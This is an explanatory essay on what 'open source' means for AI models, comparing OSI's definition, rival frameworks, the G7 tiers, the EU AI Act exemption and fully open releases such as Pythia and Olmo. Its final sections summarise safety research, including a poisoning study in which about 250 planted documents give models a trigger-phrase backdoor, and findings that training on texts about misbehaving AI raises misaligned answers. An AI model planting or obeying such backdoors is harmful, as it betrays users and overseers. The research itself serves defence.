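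RL can do more than bring out what a model already knows. In *Mirage or Method?*, correct rewards raised scores on a set of logic puzzles from 1.5% to 42.6% for Qwen and from 0.8% to 21.0% for Llama, while random rewards raised Qwen's only to 10.2% and lowered Llama's to zero. Researchers who have only open weights can repeat an experiment on another model family, include a run with random rewards and test on newly generated questions. These checks can show that a result depends on the model, but researchers need the training data to find out which part of the model's training was responsible.

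## Open-source models: the rival definitions and the law

Some people would call Alibaba's Qwen models open source because anyone can download them, while others reserve the term for models whose training data outsiders can examine. The label also matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties.

The disagreement goes back to software. Open-source software gives people four freedoms: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Studying and modifying a program take more than permission. Computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from text that programmers write. A programmer can change a rule in that text in minutes, but might need days to find the same rule in the machine code. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains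 the usual definition of open-source software and approves licences, therefore requires developers to supply the text. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the text must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program".

### What is the source of a model?

A trained model has no obvious equivalent of source code. Its weights resemble machine code in that a computer produced them and people can't read them. But developers routinely modify weights, which programmers rarely do with machine code. For example, a hospital that wants a model to write discharge letters would fine-tune existing weights, even if it had all the data needed to train a model from scratch.

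Other changes require the training data. Suppose a model was trained on someone's medical record and can reproduce it. Fine-tuning may teach the model to refuse, but someone might still be able to extract the record from the weights. To get a model that wasn't trained on the record, a developer has to delete it from the data and train again from scratch, which takes the data, the training code and a lot of computing power. So the preferred form depends on the change a person wants to make.

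The Open Source Initiative gave its answer in October 2024, in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. A developer has to provide:

- The weights and other parameters, on terms that OSI approves. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints and the final optimizer state as things a developer might include, but doesn't require them.
- The complete code for training and running the model, under a licence that OSI approves. This covers the code that filtered the data and the settings used in training.
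- Enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including any it can't share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered that data. It must also list the data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee.

The licence must allow all four freedoms for any purpose, though it may require people to release modified versions on the same terms. The same conditions apply whether the developer calls its release a "model" or just "weights". OpenAI's gpt-oss doesn't qualify, because OpenAI published neither the model's training code nor a list of its training data.

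OSI's explanations of the data rule are stricter than the rule itself. The definition requires descriptions and lists, but the FAQ divides data into four classes and says developers must share one of them.

| Class of data | Example | What the FAQ requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A dataset that anyone may copy and pass on | Share it |
| Public | Web pages that anyone can currently read | Say where to get it |
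| Obtainable | A newspaper archive that is for sale | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable | Patients' records | Describe it in detail |

The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) likewise describes the rule as requiring the complete training data, or detailed information about it when the developer can't distribute it. A developer that followed only the definition could link to an openly licensed dataset without supplying the copy it had used. If the dataset later changed or disappeared, nobody could check what the model was trained on.

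### The case for allowing secret data

OSI mainly argues that developers often can't lawfully share the data they train on. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to have them published. EU copyright law lets developers train on some copyrighted works but gives them no right to pass copies on. Copyright law also varies between countries, so data that is free to share in one may not be in another. Almost any large dataset contains some copyrighted material by accident, and OSI doesn't think a model should lose its open-source status because someone finds such material.

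OSI also argues that developers don't necessarily need the original data to modify a model. Volunteer groups in its consultation judged that the code for training and data processing mattered more. With that code and a good description of the data, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. Another developer could leave out the private data and train a new model on the rest. Requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to models trained on data that anyone may share, which OSI expects would be a tiny niche.

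At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla, SUSE and the Eclipse Foundation, had endorsed OSI's definition by December 2024, according to Cassel's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, supported the definition in OSI's announcement, saying that its data rule goes further than what many supposedly open-source models do (quoted in ADMIN Magazine, *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*, 2024).

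### The objection that study and modification need the data

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, wants OSI to repeal the definition. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objects that without a model's training data, the public can't reproduce how it was built. Kühn says OSI dropped the requirement to release this data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and that this favoured companies with a financial interest in the label. Kühn is less certain what the right rule would be, and expects it to take at least a decade to work out. Kühn thinks OSI should have published recommendations in the meantime rather than a definition, because companies that rely on a definition will make it very hard to tighten.

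The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which first set out the four freedoms, is firmer. It says, as quoted by FOSS Force, that a machine-learning application isn't free unless all its training data and the related scripts are. In slides presented in 2025 at FOSDEM, a free-software conference, the FSF also said that people should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. Another critic, Tom Callaway, warned in a remark quoted on LWN that making training data optional is a loophole that would devalue the term "open source" everywhere else.

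Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, considered acting on this objection. Its *General Resolution* (2025) contains a proposal by Mo Zhou to keep models out of the main part of Debian's software archive if their developers hadn't released the original training data or program. According to an appendix to the proposal, such models might still meet OSI's definition. Zhou later withdrew the proposal.

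OSI replies that its software definition doesn't require reproducibility either. Two people can compile the same source code and get slightly different machine code, and the program is still open source. This comparison seems weak, because both people have all the source code, whereas someone without the training data is missing part of what went into the model. OSI argues more convincingly that weights, unlike machine code, are a practical starting point for many changes.

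The privacy argument is also stronger for some models than for others. A hospital probably couldn't publish its patients' records, but most of a language model's training text comes from web pages that anyone can read. Ai2 published the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's data mix, so publication at that scale is possible. This doesn't prove that it is lawful in every country, and a company with more money may be more likely to be sued.

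OSI could probably also have required developers to publish their training data and still had a definition that some models met. Five models passed when volunteers tested the definition: EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5. Their developers had trained all five mainly on datasets that outsiders could download or rebuild, so a rule requiring publication need not have excluded them. A rule requiring a free licence for every document would have excluded them, because most web pages don't have one. Critics sometimes treat these two rules as one, but outsiders only need the data to be published to check what a model trained on.

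The dispute over Qwen shows how much data information would help. If Alibaba had met OSI's definition, researchers could have searched its listed public datasets for MATH-500 questions and read the code meant to filter them out. They might have found that Qwen was trained on a particular question. But if Alibaba had kept some of the data private, they could not have shown that a question was absent from the training data, or counted how many times it appeared.

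Others think the definition is too strict. OSI's Jordan Maris acknowledged this criticism in a talk reported by Joomla Community Magazine, which notes that no major commercial release met the criteria. OSI regards version 1.0 as a starting point, but it was still current in November 2026, when OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings about the definition's future.

### Other ways to classify a release

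Other groups have tried to avoid the argument by giving different names to different kinds of release. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate completeness, meaning how many parts of a model the developer published, from openness, meaning whether each part has a licence without restrictions. Their framework, which the Linux Foundation supports, lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes:

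- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the data used for testing.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, the code that processed it, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper.

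A model qualifies for a class only if it has every component the class requires. A restrictive licence on any of them rules the model out of that class, and out of the framework altogether if the component belongs to Class III. The one exception is training data for Class I, which may have any licence or none. White and colleagues thus require developers to publish the data but not to license it openly, while OSI requires neither if the data cannot be shared.

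OSI based the checklist for its definition on this framework, as it noted when it released an early draft, but the two have different requirements. OSI's definition requires the data-processing code, which the framework requires only for Class I. The definition doesn't require evaluation results, which Class III does, so a model could meet the definition without qualifying even for Class III. The framework is also unclear about whether developers have to include the final optimizer state. It first uses "should", then "must" when applicable. Under the stricter reading, hardly any open-weight model would qualify for Class III.

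The Open Weight Definition treats training data as the true source of a model, the opposite of OSI's view. The Open Source Alliance introduced it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* (2025). OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* says that people should call a model "open weight", not "open source", if its data is unavailable or lacks a suitable licence. The text follows OSI's software definition as closely as possible, so the weights still need a licence that lets people use and share them freely. Sam Johnston, who convened the alliance and is a critic of OSI, describes in his forum post *The Missing Third Leg* how he transcribed all 18 of OSI's public meetings on its definition to trace how the data requirement had dropped out. The Open Weight Definition is still a draft, version 0.1.

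Governments have also proposed labels. On 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted a non-binding scale with four tiers:

- "Weights Available AI" has downloadable weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts their use.
- "Open Weights AI" has the same parts under an open-source licence.
- "Open Source AI" adds the training code, and the full training data unless sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The developer has to describe any data it leaves out.
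- "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes all the training data, with no exceptions.

The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the G7 text, acknowledges that the G7's "Open Source AI" is stricter than its own definition, because the G7 text allows missing data only when sharing is impossible. This partly answers Callaway's objection, since a company couldn't withhold data just to keep a competitive advantage. But nobody is responsible for checking whether sharing was impossible, and a company could cite copyright for almost any collection of web pages.

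These definitions also use "open weight" more narrowly than Michaelov and colleagues, who set no conditions on the licence. Meta's Llama 4 is open-weight by their definition, but only "Weights Available" on the G7's scale.

### Six releases compared

OSI doesn't certify individual models. The verdicts below come from comparing the definitions with what each developer has published.

| Release | Licence for the weights | Training data and code | OSI definition | Model Openness Framework | G7 tier |
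|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 | Llama 4 Community License | Neither | Fails on licence, code and data | None | Weights available |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | MIT with an added condition | Neither | Fails on code and data | Probably none | Probably weights available |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Neither | Fails on code and data | Class III at most | Open weights |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Some code | Fails on code and data | Class III at most | Open weights |
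| IBM's Granite | Apache 2.0 | Detailed description, but not the full code | Fails on code | Class III at most | Open weights |
| Ai2's Olmo 3 | Apache 2.0 | Both | Appears to pass | Could reach Class I | Open source with open data, if its data licence counts |

Llama 4 has the most restrictive licence of the six. Any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission to use it. According to *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), products built on Llama must also display the words "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses the model or its outputs to make and distribute another model must start that model's name with "Llama". Meta does not license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the EU or companies based there. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so a laboratory in Paris has no licence to run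 one, although its staff may use products that others have built with Llama 4.

Kimi K2 is a closer case. Moonshot used the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive, but added one condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". This would not affect a researcher or a small company, but it sets different terms for larger products. White and colleagues exclude modified licences that add restrictions.

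The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow nearly any use, but neither requires developers to disclose how they made a model. OpenAI adds a short usage policy to gpt-oss that requires people to obey the law, so it creates few new obligations for most users. White and colleagues think software licences suit weights poorly because weights are data, and nobody has yet tested in court how such a licence applies to them. They recommend a data licence for the weights and a software licence for the code.

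In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a single licence that can cover everything a developer chooses to share. Nvidia plans to use it for future versions of its Nemotron language models, and Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* announces a switch to it for an existing family of models. In *For Approval* (Dolan), a Linux Foundation executive asks OSI to approve the licence. OpenMDW doesn't require developers to share any particular part of a model, so a model released under it can still have secret data.

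Some licences restrict harmful uses instead of commercial ones. BLOOM's is one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which forbid specific applications such as certain kinds of surveillance. OSI says that BLOOM would probably meet its definition under a different licence. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the FSF objects to all RAIL licences, partly because they don't require the release of the training data, settings or source code that people need to control the model. Supporters of RAIL may reasonably answer that a model capable of harm needs some limits, but a model with those limits shouldn't be called "open source", because the term has always meant permission to use something for any purpose.

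Olmo 3 is the only release in the table that provides both data and code, but Ai2 offers the data under a database licence, which isn't on OSI's list of software licences. Ai2 also can't give permission on behalf of the people who wrote the web pages in the data, so not every page is free to republish. Stasenko (2026), in *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, argues that no AI, including OLMo, is open source in the sense that software is. Stasenko runs Pleias, a company that trains models on openly licensed text.

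### Open-washing

"Open-washing" means presenting a model as more open than it is. White and colleagues apply the term to companies that promote models as open source although their licences are restrictive or important parts are missing. The companies may gain customers' goodwill and perhaps lighter regulation. People who trust the label may build on a model before discovering that they can't sell the result or find out what data the model was trained on.

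Some misleading labels are unintentional. White and colleagues cite a survey of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which about 65% of models and 72% of datasets had no licence. Without a licence, people generally have no clear permission to reuse a file, even if they can download it. Some developers also fine-tune a model that has a restrictive licence and release the result under Apache 2.0, which they have no right to do. Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model should therefore check the original model's licence too.

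RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst Stephen O'Grady, applied the G7's tiers to 68 models. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as "Weights Available" and 20 as "Open Weights". None of the 40 downloadable models qualified for either of the open-source tiers. O'Grady chose competitive models and left out OLMo and Pythia, which publish their data and code, so the result applies only to popular models.

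Models look more open when judged by their licences alone. The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's latest report have OSI-approved licences. OSI warns that this doesn't mean the models meet its definition of open-source AI.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, not on whether their models are open source. The average fell from 58 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company could score well by disclosing a lot about a model that nobody can download. Despite IBM's high score, O'Grady classified its Granite models as "Open Weights" because IBM had documented the training without publishing the code.

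The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, is closer to a test for open-washing. It rates a model as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 features, including its data, code, documentation and licence. Someone who needs a particular part for an experiment can see whether it is missing, so the separate ratings are more useful to them than a single score.

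O'Grady thinks it would be best if companies said "open weights" and left "open source" for software. This would end much of the open-washing without requiring anyone to publish more. But if companies found that "open weights" impressed customers just as much, they would have one less reason to publish more.

### The European Union's separate test

The EU's AI Act sets its own conditions for open-source general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models, and doesn't refer to OSI's definition. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. The developer doesn't have to publish the training code or training data, so most models classed as "Open Weights" on the G7's scale could meet these conditions.

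*Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) lists which licences comply with the EU's AI Act as an unresolved problem of open AI. The European Commission had given its interpretation in guidelines that July. Under these guidelines, a licence may require people to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. It may not limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or impose restrictions on companies above a certain number of users. Llama 4's licence fails on the last point and also withholds rights from developers in the EU. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't single out particular people or groups. Some RAIL licences might therefore pass in the EU even though OSI and the FSF reject them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle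 what the Act means.

The model must also be free of charge. A developer fails this condition if it gives the model to academics but charges businesses, or if people can't use the download without buying support. It can also fail by requiring users' personal data, unless it uses the data only to improve security or compatibility. Developers may charge for optional services, so a company can publish weights and also sell access to the same model through an API.

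Developers who pass are exempt from three duties.

| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
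| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The Act still requires the copyright policy and the summary because, as its introduction states, publishing a model's weights reveals little about its data. Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers name their large public datasets and, for web text, the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A researcher could learn from the summary that a model had trained on a popular maths website, but not whether it had seen a particular question. The data information that OSI requires is considerably more detailed.

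The exemption frees developers from providing technical documentation on how they trained the model, where its data came from and how they selected that data. OSI wants much the same information published. A company can therefore release weights under Apache 2.0, keep its methods secret, and avoid documenting them for the authorities. The exemption makes sense if published materials replace the official documentation, as they do for Olmo 3 but not for gpt-oss.

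OSI's 2025 report argues that regulators need a clear definition for this reason. Lawmakers granted the exemption because they expected open-source AI to help research and innovation, and OSI thinks that hidden restrictions and missing information defeat that purpose. Companies that build on a model also need information about its data to check for bias, copyright problems and deliberate tampering.

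The Act also exempts complete AI systems under open-source licences from most of its rules, unless they are high-risk (such as systems that select job applicants), fall under one of its prohibitions, or have to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

### Why powerful models lose the exemption

A model has systemic risk, in the Act's terms, if its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a developer can argue against the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the line. A common estimate of the number of operations is

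6 × weights × training tokens.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. For a mixture of experts, only the weights that each token uses count. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

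The exemption stops at this point because a model's dangers don't depend on its licence. The Act's introduction adds that safety measures may be harder to apply after an open release. A company can add a filter to its own chatbot at any time, but not to copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Developers of the largest open-weight models must therefore assess the risks under the same rules as developers of closed models. The Act still allows them to publish the weights, although some people have proposed a ban. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which also covers access for outside evaluators.

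People who retrain a model rarely take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A university that trains an adapter on an open-weight model will use far less than that.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

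Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, so the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 have another eight months. The duties already apply to OpenAI for gpt-oss, which it released three days after the cut-off, and to Ai2 for Olmo 3. Both developers must have a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content even if they qualify for the exemption.

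The Commission has less power to stop people from using an open-weight model than a closed one. If it ordered OpenAI to withdraw a closed model, OpenAI could switch off access for everyone in the EU the same day. An order to withdraw gpt-oss would stop OpenAI from distributing the files in the EU, but anyone who already had them could keep running the model.

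## Fully open models

A fully open model is one whose developer publishes the weights, training data and training code, usually with checkpoints from training. Ettinger and colleagues call the complete set the "model flow", which includes every stage, checkpoint and piece of data, and all the software the training depended on. One way to judge a release is by whether an outsider could resume training at any stage with one change. This requires the optimizer state and the order of the data as well as the weights, and a release may provide all of these for only some stages.

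### The main releases

| Release | Weights | Training tokens | Checkpoints | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model | Chat versions, and part of the original dataset |
| Marin (2025) | 8 and 32 billion | About 13 and 6 trillion | At least one per phase of training | A fixed recipe |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion | From every stage | An exact record of the text sampled |
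| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8 and 70 billion | About 19 and 17 trillion | Major ones, plus one per post-training stage | An unrestricted download |
| Olmicro (2026) | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion | 1,707 in all | Chat versions |

EleutherAI built **Pythia** for studying how models learn. Every size was trained on the same text in the same order (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023), so differences between the models come from their size or from chance. Pythia's main weakness now is its age. Ai2 notes that the largest model does about as well as guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

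**Olmicro** applies Pythia's approach to a current architecture. Ai2 trained all five sizes in the same three stages and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of that training. The largest model averages 56.5 on Ai2's benchmark suite, compared with 56.7 for SmolLM3 3B, which trained on more than twice as many tokens. Pythia is still better for isolating the effect of model size, because Ai2 trained its larger Olmicro models on more text than the smaller ones, so a comparison of the finished models mixes the effects of size and data. Researchers can compare checkpoints trained on the same amount of text, but the smaller model would then be further through its training schedule.

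**Apertus** comes from three Swiss public institutions, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe how they continued pretraining the two 2025 models, this time with images and audio. The 2025 models had been trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. By the usual formula, the larger model took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in total, a little below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The team used only openly available data, and if a website's owner had told crawlers to stay away, it also removed that site's pages from older crawls. It trained the original models in a way that discouraged word-for-word memorisation, which is good for privacy but makes Apertus a poor subject for studying how models normally memorise. People must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the finished models.

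**Marin**, a project led from Stanford, also opens up its research process. Its members describe experiments publicly before running them and leave the failures on record. They changed the data mix for the 8-billion-weight model several times during training, as commercial developers probably do. Outsiders can see every change but can't easily tell what effect each one had.

In March, Ai2 (2026) also released Olmo Hybrid, which builds on Olmo 3 by combining the usual architecture with layers that keep a compact running summary of the text. Ai2 reports that it matched the smaller Olmo 3 model on MMLU after training on 49% fewer tokens. Olmo Hybrid also used an improved data mix, so the architecture may not account for all of that reduction.

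### Nvidia's Nemotron

Nemotron is harder to classify. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion weights, nearly eight times as many as the largest Apertus model. Nvidia released the base model, the finished model at two levels of precision, and the model that scored answers during reinforcement learning. It also published new datasets, including synthetic legal text and 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub. In one experiment, adding the legal text to a smaller Nemotron model's pretraining data raised its score on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7.

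Nvidia's policy for the Nemotron 3 family is to publish the data it has the right to redistribute and keep the rest private. Because the release is partial, outsiders may be able to confirm that a test question was in the data, but they can't rule it out. Nvidia also hasn't released any checkpoints from partway through pretraining. The Nemotron 3 models are therefore open-weight with a lot of supporting material, but not fully open. They might still qualify for the G7's "Open Source AI" tier, which allows developers to withhold data they can't legally share.

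A model's later training stages are sometimes much more open than its pretraining. For *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra further on olympiad mathematics. It published the example proofs, the problems used for RL, the RL recipe and a checkpoint after each of the two stages. Outsiders with enough hardware can repeat or change these stages, but not the pretraining.

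Other developers have reused Nvidia's data. Nvidia's datasets make up at least 19% of the tokens in the training mix described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), with some datasets repeated up to six times. A partial release can therefore help people train models even if it leaves auditors with gaps.

### Which training text lies behind an answer?

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages of a model's answer in the model's training data. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning them all for each answer would take too long, so the tool uses a prebuilt index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

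Suppose the entire training data is "the cat sat on the mat". The sorted index is:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

If the model then writes "my cat sat on a chair", the tool works as follows:

1. For each word of the answer, find the longest match that starts there. The text "cat sat on a chair" would go just before "cat sat on the mat" in the index. The longest match always comes from one of the two entries next to that place, so a single search is enough. Here it finds "cat sat on". Starting from the next two words gives "sat on" and "on". Discard any match that lies inside a longer one, which leaves "cat sat on".
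2. Keep the most distinctive matches. The tool multiplies together the frequency of each token in the training data and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the data have a product of one in a million. Three that each make up 0.001% have a product of one in a million billion, so the tool would prefer them.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages from the training data for each match.
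4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation, using a standard search-engine formula.

Each comparison in a sorted list rules out half of the remaining entries, so searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the tool took 4.46 seconds per answer. The tool's top-ranked documents were moderately relevant, with an average GPT-4o score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

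In one example, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME maths competition, and the tool found one line of the model's working in the post-training data. The line calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. Many textbooks contain that calculation, so the match doesn't show that the model had memorised the solution. Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as the cause of an answer.

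The tool also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, which break up exact matches. On passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool scored roughly 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It did better than the rival on seven-token passages, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

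Researchers can retrain a model on changed data to test whether a piece of text caused a behaviour, which is practical for small post-training datasets. Ai2 describes how the interpretability company Goodfire used Olmo's preference data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples, then tested targeted fixes that kept the wider benefits of the training. Without those tests, the link found by tracing could have been a coincidence. Pretraining data is harder to test this way, but outsiders can still narrow down which text shaped a behaviour. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that writing with a lot of dialogue between people had an outsized influence on the model's social reasoning.

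### When does a behaviour appear?

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to study why models do better on some questions than others. To test whether a model does better at arithmetic with numbers it has seen more often, they counted how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data, then measured accuracy at a series of checkpoints.

For the first 65,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, accuracy had little to do with how often the terms appeared in the training data. After that, a correlation appeared, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. Researchers with only the final weights could not have counted the terms or found when the correlation began, and those with only a small model would have seen almost no correlation.

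Researchers can use checkpoints to date a change in a model only to the interval between two saved copies. For most of Pythia's training, that interval was 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The training text from that interval didn't necessarily cause the change, which may have been building for much longer. Researchers can test whether it did by resuming training from an earlier checkpoint with different text. Biderman and colleagues used this method to replace masculine pronouns with feminine ones for the last 7% or 21% of training, which reduced the models' gender bias on the tests they used.

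### What happens when some of the data is left out?

Developers can try to make a model safer by removing dangerous material from its pretraining data. OpenAI says it did this for gpt-oss with text about hazardous biology. Outsiders can't measure how much difference this made, because there is no public version of gpt-oss trained without the filter.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made that comparison by pretraining several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. To filter out text related to biological threats, they flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

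The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The team then attacked them by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models whose developers had added safeguards after pretraining. This resistance is important for open-weight models because anyone can fine-tune them.

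The experiment has important limits. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could do with more. The tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack.

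Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made the filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to other abilities. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the compute.

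Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI make models behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data containing different amounts of this text. Adding synthetic documents about AI behaving badly made the models behave worse, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The models were answering test questions, so it is less clear how they would act on real tasks.

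### What full openness costs

Repeating a small training run is now affordable for many universities. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on eight Nvidia B300 processors, and the largest takes about a week on 128. At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, the smallest costs about $1,000 and the largest about $108,000. Testing the effect of leaving out data takes at least two runs, and more to measure how much the results vary by chance.

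The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If that applied to Olmo 3 Think, whose final run cost an estimated $2.75 million, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million. Ai2 argues that publishing the exploratory work saves other laboratories from paying to repeat it. That is probably true, but Ai2 still has to raise the money to do the work.

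Fully open releases also require a lot of storage. A thousand checkpoints of the larger Olmo 3 would fill 64 terabytes, excluding optimizer states. In August, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage on the platform to nearly 2,000 terabytes.

Copyright and privacy limit what developers can share. Pythia was trained partly on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. A Danish anti-piracy group got the collection's host to take it down in 2023, so anyone who wants to repeat Pythia's training has to find another copy and accept the legal risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like theirs can make copyrighted text and personal information in training data easier to find. Developers of closed models may have used similar material, but they are less exposed to complaints because outsiders can't search it.

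Some developers publish a list of links to web pages to avoid distributing copies, but links can stop working. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Pages also change, so a dataset rebuilt from links could differ even if all of them still worked. The Apertus team lists its datasets with the exact versions it used, which helps as long as the hosts keep those versions. Removing a page at its owner's request respects the owner's wishes but makes the original training harder to repeat.

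Fully open models also trail open-weight models, according to Xu and colleagues, although the smaller Apertus 1.5 beat all the models in their comparison at following instructions. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, describes Olmo as far from the frontier even among models of its size, and thinks fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been. Excluding restricted data may account for some of the gap, but a lack of money is probably the larger cause.

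### Do findings on small open models apply to frontier models?

Some findings hold across a wide range of model sizes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to teach models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Another encouraging result is that Rathi and Radford's filtering worked better as the models grew.

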